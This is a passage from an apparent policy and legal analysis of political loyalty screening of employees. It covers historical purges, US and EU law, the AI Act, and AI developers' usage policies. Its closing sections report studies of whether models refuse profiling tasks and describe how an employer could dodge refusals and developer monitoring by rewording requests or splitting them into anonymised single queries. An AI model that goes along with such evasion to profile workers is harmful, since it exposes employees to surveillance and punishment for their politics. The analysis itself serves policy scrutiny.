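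Under the decree, hiring authorities routinely sent applicants' names to the domestic intelligence service. If the service had something on file, such as a candidacy or attendance at a demonstration, the authority could question the applicant about it at a hearing. The decree covered right-wing extremists too, but most of those it affected were on the left. Many were teachers, and some were postal workers or train drivers, whose politics had little bearing on their work.

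The figures usually cited for the whole country are estimates:

| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People checked | 3.5 million |
| Formal proceedings over suitability | 11,000 |
| Disciplinary proceedings | 2,200 |
| Applicants refused | 1,250 |
| Employees dismissed | 265 |

About one person in 2,800 was refused a job. As in the United States, this figure understates the program's reach because it leaves out people who never applied, or who avoided a meeting or petition in case it ended up in a file. It also doesn't show whether the 1,250 people refused would have been bad public servants. The authorities were predicting what people might do in a crisis that never came, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

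The Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty in 1975 and allowed authorities to treat party membership as one factor in judging an applicant. In Vogt v. Germany (1995), the European Court of Human Rights took a different view of a dismissal. Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and was an active member of the DKP. The state suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her. Nobody had complained about her teaching. Pupils, parents and colleagues thought highly of her, and there was no evidence that she had tried to indoctrinate anyone or had made anti-constitutional statements outside school.

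The judges ruled by ten votes to nine that dismissing Vogt had violated her freedom of expression and association. They accepted that a democracy may demand loyalty from its civil servants, and that Germany had historical reasons for doing so. But they found that Germany applied the duty in the same absolute way to every civil servant, whatever their job, and that dismissal was a very severe penalty for a teacher who had done nothing wrong at work. The narrow vote suggests that there was a persuasive argument on the other side, that a state may respond too late if it waits for extremist officials to act.

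The judgment gave less protection to people who had never been hired. In 1986, the same court had declined to intervene in two German cases because it saw them as disputes about access to the civil service, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee. Vogt won partly because she already had a permanent post. By the figures usually cited, refused applicants outnumbered dismissed employees by nearly five to one.

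Officials were slow to express regret. Brandt later called the decree a mistake. The federal government stopped routine queries in 1979, but Bavaria kept them until 1991. In 1987 a commission of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found that West Germany had breached the convention against discrimination in employment. Lower Saxony later appointed a commissioner to examine what had happened to those affected, and the state government of Baden-Württemberg funded a historical study at Heidelberg University. Baden-Württemberg's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, had belonged to a Maoist group as a student and had nearly been kept out of teaching. In 2023, after the study appeared, he wrote that it had been wrong to place a whole generation under suspicion, but that the authorities might have been right to act against some individuals.

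### Turkey and the ByLock app

Turkey's purge followed a coup attempt in July 2016, when part of the army tried to overthrow the government and more than 200 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied involvement. Gülen's movement ran schools and businesses, and its followers had risen to senior positions in the police and courts. The state had good reason to investigate who had taken part in the coup attempt, but it set out to remove everyone connected with the movement, and dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree.

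One of the main proxies was use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from the app's server and concluded that Gülen's followers used the app to communicate in secret. In 2017 Turkey's highest criminal court held that only members of the organization used ByLock, and that using it could therefore prove membership of an armed terrorist group. Yet for a time anybody could download ByLock from ordinary app stores.

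The way investigators identified users was a second source of error. They relied partly on phone companies' records of which subscribers had connected to the server's internet addresses. Such a record shows that a phone contacted an address, but not that its owner opened ByLock, created an account or wrote a message. Digital forensics experts working with defense lawyers found that several unrelated apps, including a music player and apps for finding prayer times, contained hidden code that connected phones to the ByLock server without their users' knowledge.

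In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor acknowledged that 11,480 phone lines had been redirected in this way. The number is often quoted as a count of people, which may be slightly different, and it includes only the errors investigators had found by then. For comparison, the authorities identified about 100,000 ByLock users altogether. Some of those wrongly accused had already lost their jobs or gone to prison.

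Removing the redirected phones corrected one technical error but did not settle what using ByLock proved. The European Court of Human Rights considered this question in Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023). Turkish courts had sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to a terrorist organization. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock. The courts also cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, all of which had been legal.

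The court found three violations. First, the conviction broke the rule that nobody may be punished without a clear basis in law. Under Turkish law, the offense required knowledge of the organization's terrorist aims and an intention to take part in them. The Turkish courts treated use of the app as proof of both, which made a conviction almost automatic. Second, the trial was unfair because Yalçınkaya could not examine the raw ByLock data or get an effective answer to his objections. Third, treating his union membership as supporting evidence violated his freedom of association.

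About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting at the European court, and it told Turkey to address the problem generally, not just in Yalçınkaya's case. Turkish ministers rejected the ruling. Yalçınkaya got a new trial, but in September 2024 a Turkish court convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025 the European court found violations in the cases of 239 more applicants.

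Review inside Turkey reversed only a minority of the dismissals. A commission set up in 2017 to hear complaints about the emergency decrees had decided 127,292 applications by January 2023 and accepted 17,960, or 14%. The other 86% were not necessarily disloyal, since the commission worked mostly from files, without hearing applicants in person, and relied on much the same indicators as the original dismissals.

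### What software would change

An LLM would remove some of these errors. It can read an employee's own words, which are better evidence than membership of a club. Unlike an informant's report, an employee's own message isn't shaped by someone else's grudge, and the employee can explain it if the employer discloses it. Showing an employee a flagged email also puts no undercover agent at risk, so the FBI's best argument for secrecy does not apply. But an employer may find other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the supplier's methods or preventing staff from evading the system. The Turkish courts denied Yalçınkaya the raw data even though it came from a server rather than an informant.

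Mistaken identity would probably become rarer, because work accounts carry unique names. The 44 Americans who shared a name with a suspect would have been easy to tell apart in a company directory. New technical errors, like the redirected phones in Turkey, could replace it and may be harder to notice. An employee accused of belonging to an organization knows whether the accusation is true, but a music fan whose phone had secretly contacted a server needed a forensics expert to find out what had happened.

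Software would also remove the practical limits on screening, because an LLM can read everyone's messages every day. The State Department's board took five years and the part-time work of 82 officials to close 635 cases, and another 110 were still waiting. Investigating everyone that thoroughly was impossible, so most employees were protected from anything beyond a name check.

Changing the standard for disloyalty would be just as easy. A manager could lower the threshold on a loyalty score in a few seconds and apply it to years of stored messages overnight. Unless someone kept a record, an employee cleared in March and accused in April might never learn that only the threshold had changed. In 1951, by contrast, the American government needed a presidential order to replace "reasonable grounds" with "reasonable doubt", and boards then had to rehear cases one at a time. The order was public,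 so employees and newspapers knew about the change.

When American loyalty boards dismissed few people, Congress demanded a stricter test. The Eisenhower administration wanted larger numbers, so it also counted ordinary dismissals and dismissals for drunkenness. A manager who expected to find many disloyal employees, but saw almost no flags on a loyalty dashboard, would have a similar reason to lower the threshold for flagging someone, and could do so without holding a hearing.

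Appeals would not speed up along with the screening. Chasanow waited 13 months for an apology, Service waited six years for a Supreme Court ruling, and Vogt won in Strasbourg eight years after a court first ordered her dismissal. Each case needed lawyers, witnesses and judges, who still have to deal with one person at a time.

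## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

No US federal law or EU law bans loyalty inference by name. Older rules on political dismissals, personal records and discrimination cover parts of it, and which ones apply depends mostly on the employer. The EPA chemist has constitutional rights against the government as an employer, while a chemist doing the same work for a paint company has no such rights against the company but may have some protection under labor or state law. In France or Germany, data protection law would restrict the search itself, before anyone acted on the results.

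### When an American government may judge staff by their politics

American politicians long gave government jobs to their supporters, a practice called patronage. In three cases, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and association, forbids this for most of those jobs.

In Elrod v. Burns (1976), a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed Republican employees because of their party. The Supreme Court sided with the employees but made an exception for policymaking posts, where an elected official needs people who will carry out the program voters chose. In Branti v. Finkel (1980), which concerned two Republican lawyers in a New York public defender's office, the Court refined the exception by requiring the employer to show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the particular job effectively, so calling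 someone a "policymaker" is not enough.

Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois (1990) is the closest of the three to loyalty inference. The state's governor had frozen hiring and made agencies ask his office for exceptions. According to the people who sued, the office checked whether candidates had voted in Republican primaries and had donated to the party or worked for it. By five votes to four, the Court extended the rule from dismissals to hiring, promotions, transfers and recalls after layoffs.

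A president can therefore insist on a loyal head of the EPA but can't dismiss a chemist for being a Democrat. Posts in between, such as a career job drafting regulations, are harder to classify. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, finalized a rule that lets the president move career posts that influence policy into a category with fewer protections against dismissal. OPM expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. The rule prohibits political loyalty tests, but employees in those posts would find it harder to challenge such a test.

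An employee whom the software wrongly labels an opponent can still sue. In Heffernan v. City of Paterson (2016), a New Jersey police detective picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors concluded he was backing the mayor's opponent and demoted him. The Supreme Court held that the employer's motive mattered, even though the detective was not taking part in the campaign.

The Court treats punishment for a remark differently from punishment for party affiliation. For a remark, it weighs the employee's interest in speaking about public affairs against the employer's interest in running the office. In Rankin v. McPherson (1987), a Texas constable had fired a clerk who, after hearing that someone had shot President Reagan, told a colleague she hoped the next attempt would succeed. The Court ruled for her, five to four, partly because she had no policymaking or law enforcement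 role and the remark had not disrupted the office.

Under Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A search for hostile language could find both a government chemist's memo calling a solvent rule a mistake and the same chemist's crude joke about the President. The joke probably has some constitutional protection, but the memo may have none if reviewing the rule is part of the chemist's job.

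Under the leading opinion in Waters v. Churchill (1994), an employer may act on what it reasonably believes an employee said, after a reasonable inquiry, even if that belief is wrong. A manager who fired someone over an unchecked flag would have trouble meeting that standard, but one who first asked the employee and a few colleagues might meet it even if they still mistook a sarcastic message for a sincere one.

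### Civil service law and the Privacy Act

Federal civil service law separately forbids officials from discriminating based on "political affiliation" or conduct that doesn't affect job performance. "Political affiliation" most naturally means party, so it less clearly protects an independent who merely dislikes Elon Musk. These provisions also don't cover political appointees or several intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, whose messages Tulsi Gabbard's team reportedly wanted.

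Agencies have one lawful reason to look at political messages. The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from campaigning while on duty, so an email urging colleagues to vote for a candidate can be an offense, whichever candidate it supports. The Act restricts conduct, and complaining about a president's policy is not in itself campaigning.

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to the search as well as to its consequences. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly allows it, the person concerned allows it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. "Keeping" includes collecting and using. A label of "hostile to the President" next to the chemist's name looks very much like such a record. In Albright v. United States (1980), a federal appeals court held that the ban could apply to an agency's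 videotape of employees complaining at a meeting, even if the agency had not filed the tape under their names.

An agency would probably answer that it was investigating leaks, or that remarks made at work are a legitimate concern of the employer. Courts have sometimes allowed agencies to keep records of what employees said on the job in order to evaluate or discipline them. Those cases concerned particular employees, and the argument seems much weaker when an agency searches everyone's messages without suspecting an offense.

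The Act is also hard to enforce. Employees can win damages only for intentional or willful violations, and in FAA v. Cooper (2012) the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress alone. An employee who was labelled by the software but never punished would probably get no money.

Workers might still get a court order, as a recent case about DOGE suggests. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken federal privacy law by giving DOGE staff access to the records of tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The government had said that DOGE needed the data to modernize OPM's systems. Cote found no explanation of why this required personal information when earlier modernization projects had not. The workers won under the Administrative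 Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions, by showing that OPM had violated the Privacy Act.

The government also argued that the case was moot because DOGE's temporary organization had ended in July. Cote disagreed because the ending made a repeat less likely but did not rule it out. FedScoop reported that she had not yet decided on a remedy and that the workers wanted an order to delete any extracted data. The case concerned personnel files rather than messages, but an agency that gave its staff's chats to an outside team would face a similar demand to explain why the team needed them.

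### The loyalty question for job applicants

The best recent guide to how courts view political screening is a case about questions put directly to job applicants. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 added four essay questions to applications for non-political federal jobs. One asked how the applicant would help "advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities." Applicants also had to pick one or two orders or initiatives that mattered to them and explain how they would help carry them out.

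OPM soon played down the question. In June 2025 it told agencies that they must not use the essays to decide whether a candidate was qualified (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*, 2025). In its memo, OPM also warned managers not to treat them as an "ideological litmus test," according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025). OPM's instructions were that nobody would score the answers and that only the hiring manager and agency leaders or their delegates would read them. OPM (2026) later clarified that agencies must still include the questions in most job announcements but must let applicants skip them.

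These concessions made the question less coercive, but it still had an obvious use. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, three unions sued in November 2025, arguing among other things that politically appointed leaders could read the responses. An applicant who left the question blank might reasonably fear that those leaders would notice.

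The unions relied on Elrod, Branti and Rutan to argue that the question forced applicants to state political views, discouraged others from applying, and let officials choose people for their opinions. They also argued that the answers were unnecessary information about political beliefs, which the Privacy Act does not let an agency collect.

In June 2026 the unions asked an appeals court to order the judge to rule, complaining that he had "failed to act at all" in seven months (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling*, 2026). By the time he ruled, more than 70,000 job postings had carried the question, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, one of the groups representing the unions.

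On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole suspended the question while the case continues. Bracken reports two main grounds. First, the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking applicants for civil service posts about their political beliefs, and that the question was "not narrowly tailored." Second, applicants would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. O'Toole relied on statements from federal workers who used pseudonyms. One had reasonably understood the question as asking for her political views, which was enough of an injury to let her sue.

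The judge gave OPM seven days to notify the agencies but found that he could not stop them from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). Two weeks later OPM replaced the question. Wagner (2026), in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*, describes the new one as asking less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions. There appear to be no reports of an appeal.

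If the government has no legitimate interest in asking a chemist applying for a job about politics, it is hard to see why it would have one in inferring a serving chemist's politics from emails. The rest of the unions' case applies less well to inference software. Reading existing messages doesn't force anyone to speak, so the argument about compelled speech doesn't apply.

A challenge to message monitoring would also be harder to get into court. Every applicant could see the essay question, whereas EPA staff have only a reported warning about monitoring. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not challenge the Army's surveillance of civilians in court by claiming only that its existence discouraged them from speaking. An employee would probably need evidence that the agency had scanned their own messages or acted on the results. The records requests described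 earlier may therefore matter more than any legal argument.

### Federal policies on AI

Federal agencies must also follow internal rules on AI, mainly M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment, an assessment of likely effects, and continued monitoring. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, a person's civil liberties, privacy or access to employment. The memorandum presumes that AI used in hiring, dismissal, performance management and recommendations for discipline is high-impact.

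An agency can rebut the presumption, and in August 2026 OPM explained how to do so for hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) writes that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. But the use counts as high-impact, regardless of the written procedure, if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, or if the official's written reasons merely restate the AI's.

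This distinction makes sense for checking whether a candidate has a chemistry degree, because the official can look at the transcript. It works badly for loyalty, because no record can settle whether someone is loyal. The review would look independent but would rely on the AI's interpretation.

The memo covers hiring and doesn't mention scanning the messages of existing staff. But an agency could use its reasoning to argue that the AI decides nothing because a flag only starts an investigation. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, generally welcomed the clearer guidance but made a related criticism, warning that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards.

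Even a high-impact label only requires precautions and does not prohibit anything. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual precautions. The memo also gives applicants no rights they could enforce in court.

An updated Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive, in force since September 2026, bars improper uses of AI to monitor or track people on a large scale, or to predict their emotions or actions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). CDO Magazine reported that the previous version also banned improper profiling in retaliation for exercising constitutional rights. Scanning every employee's chats for disloyalty would seem to fall under both descriptions, though the word "improper" leaves room for argument.

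The new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that it needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Bowman argued that a rule that can be waived this way is not a rule. Because a waiver can't override the First Amendment or the Privacy Act, it removes only the restrictions the department adopted beyond what the law requires.

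### Private employers in the United States

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private company can generally dismiss an employee for supporting a candidate it opposes unless another law forbids it. Federal discrimination law covers race, religion and sex, among other characteristics, but not politics. Federal privacy law generally lets employers read messages stored on their own systems. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new staff in writing, but they need not disclose what they are looking for.

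Labor law gives some protection to political talk about working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private employees, though not supervisors, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that this covered a union newsletter that criticized the President's veto of a higher minimum wage and urged workers to vote. Two chemists at a paint company who discuss how to oppose cuts to safety inspections would probably be protected, but a chemist who only calls the President a crook would not.

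The Act also forbids employers to spy on union organizing or to give workers the impression that they are doing so. A company that searched for messages disloyal to management would easily pick up complaints about pay, where organizing often starts. In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's top lawyer proposed presuming intrusive electronic monitoring unlawful if it would discourage such activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the older ban on spying remains.

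In 2012 the law professor Eugene Volokh found that about half of Americans lived in places that protected private employees' speech or political activity to some extent. State laws vary widely, and four examples show how they would treat a remark like the chemist's on a private employer's Teams system.

| Place | What the law protects | Would it cover the message? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Political activities and affiliations, against an employer's attempts to control them | Perhaps, if the company was punishing one political side |
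| New York | Campaigning, fundraising and running for office, in the employee's own time and without the employer's equipment | No |
| Connecticut | Speech on public matters that doesn't substantially interfere with work | Perhaps, depending on how far it was part of the job |
| Washington, DC | Belonging to or endorsing a political party | No, but acting on a party inferred from it could be illegal |

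New York's law protects an employee who spends the weekend campaigning for a candidate, but not one who mentions the candidate in a work chat.

Attempts to regulate the software directly have had little success. California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. Another California bill, AB 1221, would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' political beliefs, but it stalled in 2025. Legislatures elsewhere were still "scrambling" to respond in July 2026, according to *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026).

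Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against groups protected by its civil rights law. The law covers race but not politics, so it might help an employee whom a tool flagged because of dialect. From January 2027, California privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give notice, and in many cases a chance to opt out, when they use automated technology for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. These requirements apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer could avoid them by having a person genuinely review each decision.

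### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The prohibition applies even if no one is dismissed. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers inferences. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, because a reader could deduce the orientation from the name. In Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the court added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. An employer therefore can't defend a political label by showing that the software is unreliable.

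The court's reading is so broad that it could cover any large email archive, since all of them contain some political remarks. Employers need to keep archives for ordinary purposes, and regulators have little reason to pursue a company merely for storing them. They have a far clearer case against a company that instructs an LLM to sort its staff by their opinion of the government.

None of the exceptions fits that search well. One requires explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Another covers information that people have "manifestly" made public, which might apply to the chemist's posts on an open forum but not to a private chat. A third allows processing that serves a substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards, which could support vetting for sensitive government jobs.

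Austria's postal service used demographic data to estimate which party people were likely to favor, so that parties could target their advertising. One man discovered that the algorithm had linked him to a party he didn't support, felt insulted, and asked for €1,000 in compensation. The Austrian courts treated the estimates as data on political opinions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he had to prove his distress had caused some actual damage, but not that the damage was serious. This is more generous than the American rule.

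The GDPR also limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an employer that relied heavily on a loyalty score could not avoid the limit by adding a manager who usually agreed with the score.

Employers in Europe need a justification even for ordinary monitoring. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court, found that Romania had violated the right to privacy of an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether something less intrusive would have been enough.

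Protection against political dismissal is less consistent. The EU's employment equality directive covers "religion or belief," which the Court of Justice distinguishes from political opinion. Some countries, including the Netherlands, do forbid discrimination over political views.

### Why the AI Act's bans mostly miss text

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Two of the bans cover uses similar to loyalty inference, but both depend on biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioral characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. One prohibits inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The other prohibits sorting individuals by political opinion, among other traits.

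| Rule in the AI Act | Requires biometric data? | Covers an LLM that reads emails? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Yes, according to the European Commission | Probably not |
| Ban on sorting people by political opinion | Yes, in the text of the ban | No |
| Ban on social scoring | No | Possibly |
| Duties for high-risk employment systems | No | Yes, once they start |

The ban on political sorting is clearer than the emotion ban because its wording refers to people's biometric data. The emotion ban's wording does not, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply that definition to the ban. The guidelines give sentiment analysis of written text as an example of something the ban does not cover. They don't bind the courts, which could still decide that the ban covers any method,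 including analysis of text.

The emotion ban covers biometric data but not text, so software that detects anger in an employee's voice during a Teams meeting is illegal, while software that detects it in the transcript is not. The guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric, so a tool may not infer anger from how hard and fast the chemist types, but may infer it from the words. The Chinese device that analyzed party members' faces and brain waves would probably break the ban. An LLM that read their emails would not, although it would probably reveal more about their politics.

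People have much less control over their faces than over their words, and the science of reading emotions from faces is weak. These are reasons to treat biometric tools differently, and they support the ban on them. But they don't show that text-based tools are safe, particularly when people wrote the text for a colleague and not for an assessor.

The Commission's example of sentiment analysis suggests that inferring politics from what a writer says does not count as using a behavioral characteristic. Writing style is arguably such a characteristic, since current models can sometimes identify an author from a single text. A tool that inferred politics from sentence rhythm or dialect would therefore be closer to what the law forbids.

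The ban on social scoring may be more useful, because it applies to any kind of data. It covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behavior or inferred personal characteristics, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A loyalty score built from a year of chats and used to select people for dismissal could fall under the ban. An employer would argue that work messages and dismissal belong to the same setting, so the case would probably depend on whether dismissal was disproportionate. No court appears to have decided this question.

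If no ban applies, loyalty inference at work would still count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for decisions about promotion and dismissal and for monitoring employees' behavior, and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they introduce such a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs. A person seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

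These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, as part of changes known as the digital omnibus. The delay does not affect the GDPR, which already makes most political screening of staff unlawful. But it postpones the Act's duties to inform workers in advance, which would have made a secret search easier to discover.

The AI Act excludes systems used only for national security, and the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security. If a European intelligence service searched its own officers' messages for disloyalty, the limits would come mainly from its country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

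## What AI developers prohibit and what they can enforce

A developer can forbid uses of its model that the law allows. In American states that don't protect private employees' political speech, the developer's terms may be the only rule against a company asking an LLM which of its staff oppose the president. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all publish such terms. None of these terms specifically mention screening employees for political loyalty, but several include broader bans that would probably cover it.

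### The five policies

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now issues its terms under the name SpaceXSI, and its current policy is dated August 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Microsoft last revised the code of conduct for its business AI services in April 2025, as far as its published history shows.

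| Developer | Inferring political views from text | Monitoring people | Suppressing dissent | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, if they count as "sensitive attributes" | Banned for private information, without authorization | Bans interfering with human rights | Case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic | Not named (only for biometric data) | Banned without consent | Bans finding content for a government to censor | Contracts can change the limits |
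| Microsoft | Banned without explicit consent, if they count as "sensitive information" | Ongoing surveillance banned without valid consent | No specific rule | Exempt from the ban on inference if the use is lawful and courts can review it |
| Google | Not named | Banned without consent | Bans intimidation | General exception for large public benefits |
| SpaceXSI | Not named | Not named, but bans violating privacy | No specific rule | None stated |

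OpenAI comes closest to banning loyalty inference. It prohibits customers from using its models to classify individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, and gives "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. It doesn't list those attributes, but they probably include political leanings, because OpenAI repeats the rule in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. OpenAI also bans inferring people's emotions at work and, unlike the European Commission, doesn't limit this to faces and voices. Asking one of its models whether the EPA chemist's typed messages sound angry could therefore break the rules.

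Anthropic's broad ban on surveillance prohibits customers from tracking people by monitoring their communications without consent. This includes "analysis of previously collected data," which describes searching a year of stored Teams messages. But Anthropic permits analysis that people have agreed to, which weakens the ban because an employer could argue that staff agreed when they clicked through a notice at login. A separate ban covers scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent," which an employer could read as requiring only a notice. Anthropic's guidance for AI agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is stricter about profiles built on "sensitive characteristics" and has no exception for consent.

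Anthropic lets employers use Claude to help evaluate or discipline a worker if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the worker is told that AI produced it. These conditions don't apply to internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. An employer could claim that a loyalty flag falls into this category because it only starts an inquiry. The employer also doesn't have to name the model, so a worker who learns that AI produced the recommendation might not know which developer to complain to.

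Microsoft's exemption for governments allows the EPA, as a government body that answers to the courts, to infer sensitive information about people without their consent if the use is lawful, but a paint company may not do so. American law does roughly the opposite, since the First Amendment and the Privacy Act restrict the agency and not the company. Microsoft also sells the Purview software that scans staff messages every hour, so it presumably doesn't consider ordinary compliance monitoring to be surveillance without valid consent.

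SpaceXSI makes Grok, the chatbot that DOGE reportedly used heavily. Its policy offers employees the least protection. The policy prohibits employers from violating someone's privacy or automating high-stakes decisions about someone's job, but it does not address surveillance itself.

The developer decides what counts as a breach. Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with anything from a warning to closing the account. OpenAI can withdraw access and lets customers appeal. Microsoft can withdraw access at its "sole discretion," and SpaceXSI can suspend or terminate an account. Google's policy lists no penalties. These measures all concern the customer's account, and none gives the employee a remedy.

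Developers have published little about how they apply their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any reason when they took action against them. Some developers have since become more open, but none of the five policies gives the number of customers who lost access for surveillance.

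### Whether models refuse

Models could help enforce a written ban by refusing the work, but in three published studies they mostly complied. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name forum users' party, it gave correctly formatted answers for 96.1% of the Debate.org texts and 97.4% of the Reddit ones. It therefore refused at most about 4% of the time, and probably less, because some of the unusable answers may just have had the wrong format.

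Alizadeh and colleagues asked models to profile the owners of particular Twitter accounts, a more intrusive request. GPT-4o, o3 and a version of Llama 3 that could browse the web never refused.

Törnberg's audit of racial bias in 19 models is the only one of the three with signs that models often refused to answer. Its questions included whether a writer was lazy, used drugs or had been in prison. The table shows how often six of the models gave a usable answer.

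| Model | Test that varied the name | Test that varied the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3-mini | 100% | 100% |

Törnberg attributes the Gemini models' missing answers to refusals on negative questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5's to safety filters in one passage and trouble with the output format in another. Both tests included the questions about laziness, drugs and prison, yet Haiku's answers went missing only in the first test and Gemini's mainly in the second, so the subject of the questions can't have been the whole reason. If refusals depend on incidental features of the prompt, an employer who gets one can reword the request and try again.

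None of these studies asked a model to find disloyal employees, and most of the models are from 2024 or 2025. A current model may well refuse to identify staff who are hostile to the President, but an employer could word the request differently.

### Why a ban is hard to enforce

An employer could send a model a chemist's message about a solvent rule and ask whether the writer supports or opposes the rule. A political scientist studying attitudes to regulation could send the same request. The employer can remove the names, submit the messages one at a time, and then infer each person's loyalty by adding up the model's labels in a spreadsheet the developer can't see. Refusing every such request would stop the employer, but it would also stop researchers from testing whether these labels are accurate or biased.

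A developer can learn more from the pattern of requests across an account than from any one request. For example, an account that labels 400,000 new office messages every day is unlikely to be doing political science research. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human review to look for suspicious activity, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) covers business customers.

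Developers who search for such customers have the same problem as employers who search for disloyal staff, because when the people sought are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it flags someone. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100,000 business customers screen their employees' politics, and the developer's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% (all invented numbers). It flags 18 of the 20 and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, and closing every flagged account would punish mostly innocent customers. Unlike the employer, though, the developer can check a flag, because the customer wrote the instruction in plain words. A reviewer can often settle the matter by reading the instruction and asking what it is for.

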